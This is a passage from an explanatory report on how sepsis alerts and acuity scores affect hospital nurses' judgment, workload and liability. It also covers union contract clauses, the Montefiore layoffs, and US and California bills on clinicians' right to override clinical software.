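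California's combination of minimum ratios and acuity scores prevents the worst of this, because a low score can't take the invented ward below four nurses. But a score that misses a fifth of the work won't raise staffing above four until the real need passes 60 hours, so the acuity requirement can have no effect even when everyone follows the rule. That may be why unions fight for tighter ratios as well as better scores. A table in *California Nurse-to-Patient Ratios*, from UNAC/UHCP, a union with members at Kaiser, lists four patients per nurse on medical and surgical wards next to the state's five, and the lower figure appears to be Kaiser's. At that ratio, a ward with twenty patients gets five nurses without anyone having to prove that teaching takes 36 minutes.

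CNA wants a ratio to set the minimum staffing level and the assigned nurse's assessment to determine anything above it. It argues that the 1999 law already supports this, because it ties staffing to the rules on nurses' competence and lets a nurse's legal scope of practice prevail if the two conflict. A state court confirmed that reading of the conflict clause in litigation over the ratios, but no judge has yet decided how the clause applies when a nurse and software disagree about hours.

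### Objecting to an assignment

A nurse who thinks tonight's assignment is unsafe can't wait for a committee. NNU and its affiliates give members a form for this, usually called an Assignment Despite Objection. The nurse first tells the supervisor what is wrong and asks for help. If none comes, she works the shift and records on the form how many patients she had, how sick they were and what she asked for. The hospital and the union each get a copy.

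As the form's name implies, the nurse still takes the patients, and no fifth nurse is added. But the form creates a second record of the shift, independent of the EHR. If nurses on the hypothetical ward filed one on most nights when the score was 48 hours, the forms would be evidence about the missing 12 hours. That evidence would be biased, since nurses file when they are overwhelmed and rarely when a shift goes fine. The software's record errs in the other direction, so the two together are better than either alone.

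Texas law provides for a similar objection. Under the state's Nursing Practice Act, a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would violate her duty to a patient can invoke Safe Harbor, either before she accepts the assignment or when conditions change during the shift. A peer review committee that includes nurses then judges whether she was right. In the meantime, she can generally work the assignment without risking her license for accepting it, and her employer may not retaliate. The committee reports to the hospital's chief nursing officer, who makes the final decision and can disagree with the committee. The review may take two weeks, too late to help the patients on that shift, but Safe Harbor protects the nurse from the state's licensing board, which a union form can't do. It also covers nurses without a union, who are the majority in Texas.

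Neither route determines whether the score was correct. A nurse can win a Safe Harbor review because five patients were too many for her, and the software can still assign the same five to another nurse the next night.

### Nurses who want employers to follow the score

Unions do not seem to object to acuity scores as such or want hospitals to switch them off. Kaiser's shortage policy is evidence of this. So is Sentara's tool, which began in 2016 when two ward nurses proposed it to their hospital's research forum because assignments were uneven, according to Healthcare IT News.

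Nurses in New Zealand's public hospitals enter each patient's needs into an acuity program, TrendCare, and a national scheme, Care Capacity Demand Management, is supposed to use the results to set staffing. The main nurses' union, the New Zealand Nurses Organisation, helped develop the scheme and has campaigned for hospitals to follow it. After a national strike in July 2018, the union, the health ministry and the district boards that then ran the hospitals signed an accord to put the scheme fully in place by June 2021. Some boards missed the deadline. Nurses struck again that June, partly over staffing.

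The New Zealand union's complaint is thus nearly the reverse of NNU's, because it objects that the employer doesn't hire as many nurses as the system calculates a ward needs. The score is easier to support there because the union helped write the rules and nurses enter the assessment themselves, so the score can reflect a patient's need for a lot of comfort. The drawback is the extra data entry, which American hospitals adopted automated tools to avoid. Nurses at Keck, and at Asante when charge nurses could no longer change a score, mainly lost their own input into the assessment.

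Britain's National Health Service treats nurses' judgment as a separate step from acuity scoring. English hospitals commonly use the Safer Nursing Care Tool, in which ward nurses place each patient in a category and the number of patients in each category is multiplied by a set figure to calculate staffing. Wales has its own version. *Understanding Socio‐Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems*, a study of hospitals in both countries, found that every case used formal workload tools, with ward nurses scoring their patients retrospectively for each staffing review. National guidance in England calls for professional judgment alongside the tool's figure, and a 2016 Welsh law on nurse staffing levels requires it.

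Managers, finance directors and board members take part in these reviews, which set how many nurses a ward employs over the coming months. A senior nurse who thinks the multiplier leaves out the teaching on her ward can argue for a higher number to the people who control the budget. She has no such meeting at 5 p.m. when her ward is one nurse short for the night.

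## Who carries the work and the blame when an alert is wrong

Nurses still have to respond to alerts when a ward is one nurse short. For each alert, a nurse goes to the bedside, repeats the vital signs, reviews the chart, contacts a physician and documents what happened. That time is mostly lost if the alert was wrong, but if she skips the work and the alert was right, the EHR will show that it fired and that she did nothing.

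### An hour on a false alert

Elven Mitchell, the intensive care nurse at Kaiser's Modesto hospital, told Hwang that he could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts. He has to call the attending physician, and then both write a report. He would rather spend that hour on procedures or on patients he knows are very sick. He told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from the central monitoring team are false.

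If that estimate is right, half is a good result. Kaiser's alert fires when a patient's risk reaches 8 percent, so the remote nurses must be filtering out many false alerts before anyone calls Modesto, unless Mitchell counts a wider range of problems as real. Kaiser Permanente's *Nursing Annual 2017* (2018) describes the remote nurses as critical care nurses with at least a master's degree who phone the hospital's rapid response nurse directly. The remote nurses can't examine the patient, so hospital staff have to sort out the remaining false alerts.

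Kaiser's published figures allow a rough estimate of the time lost to false alerts. If half of its 16,000 alerts a year are false and each takes one nurse an hour, the false ones take 8,000 hours, or about four full-time nurses across 21 hospitals. Kaiser assigned about 88 full-time nurses to the rapid response role, so false alerts would take less than 5 percent of their time. Physicians and bedside nurses lose time too, and the average doesn't reflect how much more a false alert matters when another patient is collapsing. Mitchell's complaint is strongest when it concerns priorities, because hospital policy makes staff evaluate the flagged patient even when they think someone else needs them more.

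Alerts add little work for each nurse in San Diego's emergency departments. Boussina and colleagues counted about 235 alerts a month there, and nurses marked 55 percent of them for immediate notification of a physician, which is about four messages a day across the whole staff.

Elaine Chen, a physician who reviewed a survey of users of an older warning system at one academic medical center, reports 247 alerts in six weeks, or about six a day. Each alert required three clinicians. If each of them spent 15 minutes, the alerts took about 4.4 staff hours a day. Physicians and nurses judged the patient stable both before and after the alert in about 80 percent of cases, so about 3.5 of those hours would have gone to stable patients. But they returned only 47 percent of the survey forms, and an alert for a stable patient isn't always false, since the system is meant to warn staff before the patient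 looks ill.

Time lost to a false alert may also harm a patient who never set one off. *Association of Registered Nurse Staffing With Mortality Risk of Medicare Beneficiaries*, a national study of sepsis patients, concluded that hospitals overlook nurses' workload as a part of sepsis treatment, and it cites evidence that delays in testing lactate and giving antibiotics are widespread. An hour spent on a false sepsis alert could therefore delay antibiotics for another patient who has sepsis. Kaiser's outcome study found no sign of such harm, since patients without alerts died about as often with the program as without it. But Kaiser had assigned nurses specifically to respond to alerts, so a hospital that sends the same alerts to nurses with full assignments can't assume the same result.

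Hospitals can reduce the work that wrong alerts create by asking for the nurse's assessment earlier. At Our Lady of the Lake Health in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, the EHR now prompts nurses to assess patients for altered mental status or suspected infection. *Nurse-led sepsis protocol saves time, lives*, published by AONL, the national organization of nurse leaders, reports that the protocol eliminates unnecessary tests and that sepsis deaths fell by 39 percent. That figure is the hospital's own, and other changes may have contributed to the drop. The reduction in tests is easier to believe, because a nurse's answer can now rule out a test that an automatic rule would have ordered.

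### Influence without authority

Hospitals measure whether nurses respond to alerts, and how they measure this affects who looks at fault. *Evaluation of Sepsis Alert Applications*, a doctoral nursing project covering 34 hospitals in one system, defined nurse compliance as notifying the patient's provider within 60 minutes of an alert. By that definition, nurses fail to comply if they examine a patient, correctly decide that the alert is false and don't notify the provider, but they can comply fully by forwarding every alert on time without examining anyone.

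Hospitals have a reason to care about the nurse's call, because nurses need a prescriber to start most treatment. Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians carry out the prescribed steps of care. Their paper, *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, treats proper sepsis care as the joint work of nurse and physician.

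This kind of influence is hard to isolate. Nurses probably respond fastest to patients who look ill, and physicians also treat those patients fastest, so the two response times could be correlated even if neither affects the other. Columbia University designed a pair of randomized trials that avoid this problem. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the trial for hospital wards, in which alerts go to the nurse, the prescriber, both or neither, depending on the patient's group. The researchers compare how soon treatment starts. If alerts to nurses alone speed it up, nurses must be getting prescribers to act, since nurses can't write most of the orders themselves.

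An effect of this kind would support the nurses' claim that their judgment matters to the outcome, but it would not give them power over the outcome, because a physician can ignore a nurse's call. The nurse may then share the blame for a delay she tried to prevent, and her best protection is proof that she called. Northern Light Health gives its ward nurses a specific place in the EHR to document each notification. This adds to their charting, but they have some reason to welcome it.

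A compliance rate also misses some of nurses' influence on care. It rises when a nurse persuades a physician to start the sepsis steps, but it stays the same or falls when she persuades him that the patient doesn't need them, even though she has influenced care just as much. A hospital could use the rate to learn how to get more alerts answered and still not know how often nurses were right to talk a physician out of treatment.

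### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

The most detailed study of nurses passing alerts to physicians is Elish and Watkins's *Repairing Innovation* (2020). It follows the introduction of Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that Duke University and its health system built to estimate emergency patients' chance of developing sepsis, so its description of the software is dated. Duke gave the alerts to rapid response nurses, who relayed them to physicians in the emergency department.

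*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some physicians were indifferent to the calls or suspicious of them. When they asked why the software had picked a patient, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, couldn't explain. She and her colleagues developed new routines that made the alerts more acceptable. *Disruption and Repair*, a talk hosted by Data & Society, which published the study, adds that the app had disrupted power dynamics and the flow of information between staff. The nurses used their knowledge of the teams' schedules to repair the disruption.

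Elish and Watkins call this repair work, the labor of fitting a new system into a hospital's existing relationships and habits. In a presentation to a federal committee, Walker (2024) argued that organizations often undervalue this labor and fail to plan for it. Acuity scores can also leave it out. Epic's standard rules use categories such as medications and wounds, with no obvious place for the ten minutes a nurse spends finding a good moment to call a skeptical physician.

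Other hospitals may need less of this work than Duke did when its first such system was new. San Diego's COMPOSER lists reasons with each alert, which would have answered some of the questions Sarro faced. But someone still has to decide whether those reasons apply to the patient and persuade any physician who disagrees.

Sepsis Watch also complicates the claim that alerts take authority away from nurses. It gave Duke's rapid response nurses a reason to call physicians about patients in the emergency department, and it depended on their skill in making those calls. The nurses became responsible for making the alerts work, while physicians still decided on treatment.

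### What the law asks of the nurse

A patient harmed by poor nursing can sue for negligence. In general, the patient must show that the nurse had a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a reasonably careful nurse in the same situation, and that this caused the harm. An employer usually has to pay for its nurses' negligence. A state licensing board judges whether the nurse is safe to practice, and it can discipline her even if the patient was not injured.

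If a nurse dismisses an alert and the patient dies of sepsis, the EHR will show when the alert fired, and the hospital's protocol will show what she was expected to do. Her defense would be that she examined the patient and had a sound reason for dismissing the alert, so it matters a great deal whether she wrote that reason down. Her lawyers could also argue that treatment an hour earlier would not have saved the patient. Even if a run of false alerts had made her doubt this one, she was still responsible for checking the patient.

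If a nurse follows a wrong alert and gives two liters of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys, the protocol would help her because she did what the hospital told her. It would not protect her completely, because nurses have a duty to question orders they should recognize as dangerous. If the patient's dialysis catheter was in plain view, a lawyer would ask why she gave the fluid.

Courts were judging nurses' failures to act on warning signs long before hospitals used risk scores. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital after a young man's toes turned dark and cold in a plaster cast and he lost part of his leg. The court said a jury could have concluded that the nurses checked his circulation too rarely, and that skilled nurses would have told the physician and, if he did nothing, the hospital's authorities.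 It also let the jury consider the hospital's bylaws and outside standards as evidence of proper care, but not as conclusive proof. On that reasoning, a sepsis protocol would be evidence against a nurse who ignored it, but would not settle the case.

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, meant to give a patient a sedative before a scan. She used an electronic medicine cabinet's override function, which releases drugs not yet listed for the patient, and took out a paralyzing drug by mistake. The patient died. The state at first took no action against her license, but its nursing board revoked it in 2021. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

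Vaught's case is a poor guide to what would happen to a nurse who dismisses an alert for clinical reasons. She mistook one drug for another, whereas Adam Hart in Nevada gave his reason for refusing the fluids. But nurses who hear the word "override" may well think of her, and her case shows that a nurse can face consequences much worse than a lawsuit.

The law also gives cautious clinicians a reason to follow standard care. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that physicians were legally safest using medical AI to confirm decisions they would have made under standard care. For nurses, the same reasoning can favor following an alert. If the hospital's protocol includes the response to the alert, following it looks like standard care, and a nurse who overrides it has to justify the departure.

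### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, had already described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) how people may assign responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over an automated system. She developed the idea from accidents including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an ethnographers' organization unrelated to the software company.

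The nurse is usually the person nearest to an alert, but she didn't choose the threshold or the number of staff on the ward, and she often can't see how the software reached its score. If she dismisses four false alerts and then a fifth that is real, an investigator who looks only at the fifth will see an accurate warning that a nurse ignored, and may conclude that the software worked. To understand her decision, the investigator would also have to consider the four false alerts and the patients she was looking after at the time.

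Vaught's supporters made a similar argument. She said that Vanderbilt's nurses routinely used the override because of problems with the cabinets, and prosecutors charged her and not the hospital. She also missed warnings on the drug itself, though, so she had more control than Elish's idea assumes. The idea fits better where someone did roughly what any colleague would have done.

It also applies less well to money than to licenses and reputations. If the hospital pays the damages, it has a financial reason to fix a bad threshold. But only the nurse can lose her license, and paying damages doesn't stop the hospital from firing her. Kaiser's design moves some of this risk away from ward nurses. They don't see the score, so if a remote nurse wrongly decides not to pass on an alert, nobody can say the ward nurse ignored it. The remote nurse makes that decision with critical care training and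 time to read the chart, but without seeing the patient.

### Moral distress

Moral distress is narrower than stress or frustration. In *Nursing Practice* (1984), the philosopher Andrew Jameton used the term for cases where a nurse knows the right thing to do but the institution makes doing it nearly impossible. Later writers have widened the term to cover uncertainty, among other things, but the original definition is more useful for testing the nurses' accounts because it is specific enough that an account can fail to meet it.

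Melissa Beebe's case comes closest to moral distress, in which a nurse knows the right thing to do but is constrained from doing it. She drew blood from her leukemia patient, which she believed was wrong, because she thought hospital rules required it. UC Davis disputes her account of the rule, but it still constrained her if she sincerely understood it that way. It is less clear that she *knew* the draw was wrong, since a physician might have shared her doubts about sepsis and still wanted the test. Her distress could be real even if the test was reasonable, in which case the hospital owed her an explanation but not necessarily a different rule.

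Hart's account doesn't fit, because he did what he thought was right and a physician then changed the treatment. If nobody had overheard the argument and he had given in and hung the fluids, his case would have been clearer than Beebe's, because the danger to the patient was greater.

Mitchell's case is somewhere in between. It has the right structure, since hospital policy can keep him with a patient he thinks is fine while he believes sicker patients need him. But he mostly describes wasted time and doesn't mention a patient who suffered as a result.

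Short staffing probably causes more moral distress than any single alert. A nurse who knows that a frightened patient needs half an hour but has only five minutes meets Jameton's definition of moral distress, even when no software is involved. If the acuity score also leaves out that half hour, she can chart everything correctly and still not get the time.

### What a license is for

A hospital administrator could answer that nurses who ask for authority are also asking for the blame that comes with it. States license nurses because their judgment can hurt people. A nurse who wants the right to dismiss an alert should expect to explain that decision if the patient gets worse, as a physician would. If nobody had to answer for overrides, patients would have good reason to fear them. The ANA's code of ethics similarly holds nurses accountable even when technology fails.

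This is largely right about the assessment itself. Nobody is better placed than the bedside nurse to notice a dialysis catheter, and a nurse who never checked the patient can't blame the alert's threshold. If nurses' judgment should prevail because it is expert, it is also hard to argue that nobody should examine it when it turns out badly.

A nurse's license covers her own practice, including whether she checked an alert, what she concluded and whom she told. She can't answer in the same way for a threshold that produces four false alerts for every real one, or for a shift with too few nurses to check them all. If she reaches a flagged patient 40 minutes late because she was with another patient who couldn't breathe, a board that judges her on the delay alone is holding her responsible for the staffing plan. In *Darling*, the Illinois court found that the evidence could support accusations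 against the hospital, including that it had failed to provide enough trained nurses at the bedside.

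## Who gets to decide: union contracts and override laws

A nurse's license gives her no say over an alert's threshold or the staffing plan. A union contract with the hospital or a law can give her that say, or some protection when she acts without it. California's legislature passed a bill in August 2026 to protect workers who override AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What a contract can secure

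Federal labor law requires a private hospital to bargain in good faith with its nurses' union over pay, hours and working conditions, but not over every business decision. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, although it must bargain over how the closure affects its workers. A hospital can similarly argue that buying a sepsis model is its own decision and that only the effects are negotiable, such as training, response times and discipline. A union can answer that an alert changes the job itself. Castillo asked Congress for a right to bargain over whether an employer adopts AI. Such a right would settle the argument in the unions' favor.

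The hospital has to bargain, but it doesn't have to agree. If talks over a new contract reach a real deadlock, the hospital can usually put its final offer into effect, and the union's main remaining leverage is a strike. The obligations nurses can enforce afterwards depend on the clauses they won.

A notice clause requires the hospital to tell the union before it introduces a tool, and usually comes with a right to discuss the tool's effects. Hospitals give up little by agreeing to either. UC Davis nurses' contract let them demand a formal discussion of the BioButton, but the hospital ran its pilot anyway. Still, notice gives nurses time to ask for terms, such as a trial on one ward with an agreed end date, while the hospital can easily change its plans.

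A committee like the one Kaiser's nurses won for Epic's acuity system gives nurses a standing place to complain, but it is only consultative if management is free to reject its advice. A stronger clause would require management to give written reasons within a fixed time, or would send the disagreement to an outside arbitrator. Hospitals have reason to resist arbitration because an arbitrator could set a staffing rule that the hospital has to pay for.

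Clauses stating that nursing judgment prevails, such as the one in the Keck memo on nursing hours, give nurses the most authority on paper. If a Keck nurse says her patient needs one-to-one care and a supervisor assigns her a second patient anyway, the union can usually file a grievance, and an arbitrator may rule months later that the hospital broke the agreement. Such a ruling comes too late to help the patient, but it makes the next supervisor more careful and gives the union something to cite.

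Even well-worded contracts have two limits. Most US nurses have no union, and unions negotiate every clause alongside pay, health insurance and pensions, so a hospital that concedes on AI will want something in return.

### The Montefiore layoffs

In July 2026, Montefiore Medical Center laid off 12 nurses who worked on insurance review, not bedside care. Nurses in that job typically read charts and argue to the insurer that a patient's stay meets the insurer's payment rules. The nurses' union blames AI and calls the layoffs a breach of the contract that followed the New York strike. The hospital disputes the union's account.

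These nurses object to losing the work. Nobody told them to follow an alert against their better judgment, so a clause protecting bedside judgment would do little for them. They need a clause on job security, and the union must then prove that AI caused the layoffs.

It is hard to prove that AI caused a layoff. Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts appeals to insurers, and reviewers who used to handle 20 cases a day can now handle 30. The department then needs a third fewer people for the same work. The union would say that AI replaced the nurses who were laid off. Managers could truthfully say that they cut staff to save money and that the remaining nurses still make every decision. If the contract bars layoffs "because of" AI, the outcome depends on which description the arbitrator accepts, and the hospital holds most of the documents.

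A clause can avoid the question of motive by, for example, barring any layoffs in a department for a year after new software arrives, or guaranteeing each displaced nurse another nursing job at the same pay. The hospital then pays for the transition even if the software had nothing to do with the cuts. Because 12 is a small number at a large medical center, such a guarantee would cost Montefiore little in a case like this one.

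The layoffs are poor evidence about alerts or acuity scores, since no one claims that either caused them. They do show that protecting a nurse's judgment and protecting her job are separate bargaining goals, because a hospital could fully honor one protection while ignoring the other.

### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (2025) on October 9, and the Senate referred it to its health and labor committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

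The bill covers anyone with a license, registration or certificate to provide health care, wherever they work, and anyone who hires them. This includes home health aides, physicians who only have admitting privileges at a hospital, and people who decide whether a health plan will pay. The 12 Montefiore nurses would have counted as health care professionals under the bill, but it would not have saved their jobs, because it forbids punishing people for overriding software but doesn't forbid replacing them with it.

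The bill defines overriding as making "a decision contrary to such output." This covers canceling an alert or declining the treatment it calls for. It doesn't entitle a nurse to edit the score itself, so a hospital could keep the score locked, as Asante did, and still comply.

Hospitals would have to let a professional override the algorithm in a timely manner if, in her own judgment at the time, doing so is appropriate for the patient. The professional would therefore decide what is appropriate, a question that NNU's Bill of Rights left open. Because her judgment at the time is what counts, a nurse who had good reason to dismiss an alert at 2 a.m. would keep her protection even if the patient turned out to have sepsis. She would have to act within her scope of practice, however, so she could refuse a treatment but not order a different one.

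The bill defines the software broadly, covering both models that learn from data and programs built on clinical guidelines, so a hospital couldn't avoid it by using an old checklist instead of a neural network. The definition fits acuity scores less well, because Epic's standard rules award points for tasks and probably neither follow a clinical guideline nor learn from data. Even if the definition did cover them, a nurse could decide that her patient needs more hours than the score allows, and the override provisions wouldn't require the hospital to supply them.

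Each hospital would also need a committee that includes any union representing its staff and has at least as many non-managers as managers. The committee would meet at least quarterly, advise on policy and report problems. The hospital would have to review the committee's advice and reports but would not have to adopt its proposals. This would guarantee more than the ANA's request for a voice, because the seats could not all go to managers such as the chief nursing officer, but management would still make the final decision.

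A less noticed provision of the bill would bar hospitals from sharing records of how often a particular professional departs from the software, except to inform patients or in legal proceedings. This would limit reporting of compliance rates for named nurses, though the bill doesn't make clear whether one manager passing a report to another counts as sharing. If a patient dies after a nurse dismisses an alert, her override record could still be used in court, so the bill protects her less from lawsuits than from her employer.

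The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, discipline, worse schedules, poor performance reviews and refused promotions. The Labor Department could impose penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. A draft print of the bill would also let workers sue for reinstatement, up to three times their losses, and statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 when an employer punishes an override.

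The draft also takes its burden of proof from the federal law that protects airline whistleblowers. Under that standard, a worker has to show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. If a hospital fired a nurse who had overridden an alert and had also charted late several times, it would have to prove that it would have fired her for the late charting alone.

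Nurses would have a weaker remedy if the hospital never let them override. The draft bill would let nurses sue over retaliation, but the duty to allow overrides is in a separate part, which the federal health department would enforce by investigating complaints. In Beebe's case, the nurse obeyed and nobody punished her, so on that reading she could have filed a complaint but not a lawsuit.

### California's AB 2575

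The California Nurses Association and the state labor federation sponsored Assembly Bill 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega. The bill changed a great deal in the legislature. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, a spring version had a definition much like the federal one, covering computerized tools that follow clinical guidelines as well as those trained on data. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, reports that the April version also required employers to give workers a written notice explaining how a system works, its limits and its data.

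In June the bill still called for notice to workers when they were hired and every year after that, with more information on request, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The final text, which the legislative tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *AB 2575* (2026), drops this disclosure duty. It covers only AI systems that infer how to produce their output and that aid decisions on the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. A sepsis alert running on fixed rules would probably fall outside it, although a nurse under pressure to obey that alert is in the same position as one under pressure to obey an AI alert. Acuity scores would probably fall outside it too, because the number of nurses on a shift isn't a diagnosis or a treatment.

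A ban on retaliation and a rule about lawsuits remained. An employer could not punish a worker giving direct patient care "based solely on" her overriding the software or relying on it. The ban would give some protection to a nurse who followed a wrong alert and hung the fluids, as well as to one who refused. The federal bill does not protect workers who rely on the software.

The bill left workers' other duties in place, including the standard of care and their employer's written procedures. A sepsis protocol is a written procedure, so that exception could have undone the protection. The drafters therefore added that a policy requiring workers to accept the software's output, or not to override it, doesn't count as a duty.

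Suppose a California nurse silences a correct sepsis alert without looking at the patient, and the hospital fires her for failing to assess him. She would have little protection, since the duty to assess doesn't come from the software. If another nurse examines a dialysis patient, refuses to give the fluids an alert calls for and is fired for not following the alert, the bill protects that nurse. The difficult case is a protocol that requires two liters of fluid for any patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The hospital would call this a clinical procedure that happens to follow an alert, and the union would call it an order to accept the alert. It isn't clear from the bill's text which is right, and most sepsis protocols look something like this.

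### Who could blame the nurse in court

AB 2575 would also have barred developers, and hospitals that chose their tools, from arguing that a nurse's failure to catch a tool's error was a superseding cause. In negligence law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between someone's carelessness and an injury, so that the careless party no longer has to pay for it. For example, a software company whose alert called for dangerous fluids could not have used this defense by arguing that the nurse should have caught the error.

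Defendants could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault. If a jury put 20 percent of the blame on her and 80 percent on the company, the bill would not have affected the 20 percent. The company could also have shown that it clearly warned the hospital about the tool's limits. The bill's bar would not have applied in malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians who provide direct care.

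The rule would mainly have affected how the software company and the hospital divided liability, since a hospital usually pays for its nurses' negligence anyway. Nurses would have benefited less tangibly, because a company could no longer have presented the person who trusted its product as the sole cause of the harm. In Elish's terms, this would have removed part of the crumple zone. But the bill dealt only with failures to override, so it would not have protected a nurse who dismissed a correct alert after four false ones.

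### The arguments and the veto

In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, said that employers want machines to overrule nurses and want nurses "to stay quiet about it." Ortega said that most Californians want a nurse to make the final call.

A coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and life science companies opposed the bill. In an August 18 letter to senators (California Hospital Association, *Vote NO on AB 2575*, 2026), the coalition objected that workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override the software without review. It argued that hospitals could face liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. It also said the disclosure forms assumed a modern AI model and made no sense for older software.

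The most serious objection is the one about peer review. A hospital has to be able to act when a nurse repeatedly dismisses alerts for patients she hasn't examined, and a law that stopped it would endanger patients. But legislators amended the bill three times after the letter, and the final text let hospitals act against a worker for any failure to meet the standard of care. The association later wrote in its *Bill Tracker* that the bill barred action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed." That is too strong, because a hospital could have punished a harmful override that fell below the standard of care, though not merely for being an override.

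The Senate passed the bill on August 31, and the Assembly agreed to the final version the same day, 51 to 16. Newsom vetoed it on September 30. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that he did so because he thought the "solely" test was impractical and the labor commissioner, who would have enforced the ban, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. According to the firm, he praised the bill's aim and urged legislators to return to it.

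The drafters had tried to meet the objection about expertise by having the commissioner decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the nurse had practiced well. In practice the two questions are hard to separate. If a hospital says it fired a nurse for poor care, the commissioner has to decide whether that was the real reason, which is difficult without some view of whether the care was poor. A clinical adviser or a panel that includes nurses could help, and Texas already asks a peer review committee to judge similar questions under Safe Harbor.

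From the unions' point of view, the "solely" test is an odd reason for a veto, because it mainly helps employers. A manager who wants to punish an override can usually find a second reason, such as a late chart entry. The test is impractical in that almost no dismissal has a single cause. The airline whistleblower standard in the draft federal bill avoids this problem, but hospitals would like it much less.

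An override of the veto looks unlikely. It requires two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, where the bill received 51.

### What California did enact

Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions put forward. Both bills he vetoed would have protected health care workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Reding nevertheless called it "a historic day in California."

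One reason is AB 1979, which her union also sponsored and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps so that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. The governor's office announced it in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), under a heading about doctors making the final call, but the law also covers nurses. The law also bars AI from performing licensed work on its own and from directing unlicensed staff who do it. That ban could affect how Kaiser sorts patient messages if regulators decide that judging a message's urgency requires a license.

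Few people seem to expect the law to cause much disruption. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported in early September that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill as too broad. But the hospital association ended up neutral, as did the medical association after the bill's author narrowed the wording, according to a Mercury News report relayed by the Chinese-language World Journal. The same report said it was unclear whether the law prohibits anything hospitals now do, and spokespeople for the bill's author and the union gave no example. The hospital association's neutrality suggests that the duty is light. The law may still help a nurse at a hospital with a rule like the one Beebe described, since a policy that makes nurses follow an alert is hard to reconcile with independent judgment.

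Enforcement is the weak point. According to Holland & Knight, a violation counts as unprofessional conduct, which the Medical Board and other professional boards police. Those boards license individuals, but hospitals usually set the policy on alerts. The firm's summary mentions no ban on retaliation, which AB 2575 was meant to provide.

Two other new laws fill some of the gap. Starting in July 2027, SB 947 forbids employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. If a dashboard shows that a nurse answered only 60 percent of her alerts on time, a manager will have to corroborate it with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review, before disciplining her. SB 503 requires developers to give hospitals documents on a tool's training data, performance, intended use and foreseeable risks. Hospitals will receive much of the information that AB 2575 was once going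 to give workers. Nurses will have to ask for it, so a right to see it would be useful in a union contract.

| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 | AB 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced October 2025 | Vetoed September 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Software | Guideline-based tools and trained models | AI that aids decisions on timing of care, diagnosis or treatment | Same as AB 2575 |
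| Punishment for overriding | Banned | Banned if the override was the only reason | No express ban |
| Punishment for following the software | Not addressed | Banned on the same test | No express ban |
| Enforcement | Federal health and labor departments, and private lawsuits in the draft | Labor commissioner | Professional boards |

### Who may call itself a nurse

Some legislators have taken the easier route of restricting how AI can be presented to patients. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that bars anything other than a person from using a nursing title, and National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* describes a similar Tennessee rule that forbids companies from presenting AI as a therapist. These laws respond to products like the $9-an-hour "nurses" that Hippocratic AI advertised. Patients ought to know when they are on the phone with an AI product.

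Title laws protect patients from being misled about who is caring for them, but they don't address whether a nurse can override an algorithm. Sepsis alerts and acuity scores don't use a nurse's title, so these laws don't cover them. In a hospital that complies fully, a licensed nurse may still need a physician's permission to skip a blood draw.

### Federal pressure on state laws

State AI laws also face a federal threat. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, in which he promised "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" and opposed "cumbersome regulation," as quoted in National Law Review. He also ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

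An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a hospital in California has to comply with AB 1979 unless Congress or a court intervenes. Rules about nurses' judgment may be harder to challenge than rules about AI models, because states have long licensed health professionals and protected workers from retaliation. A law on how hospitals treat their nurses would apply in much the same way if the warning came from a paper checklist. The federal bill has a non-preemption section, so it would add to state protections, but it comes from two Democrats in a Congress that Republicans control.

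### What the right changes on a busy shift

The protections in these bills may not cover a nurse who reaches a flagged patient late because another patient needed her. A ban on punishing overrides doesn't clearly apply to her, because she made no decision contrary to the alert.

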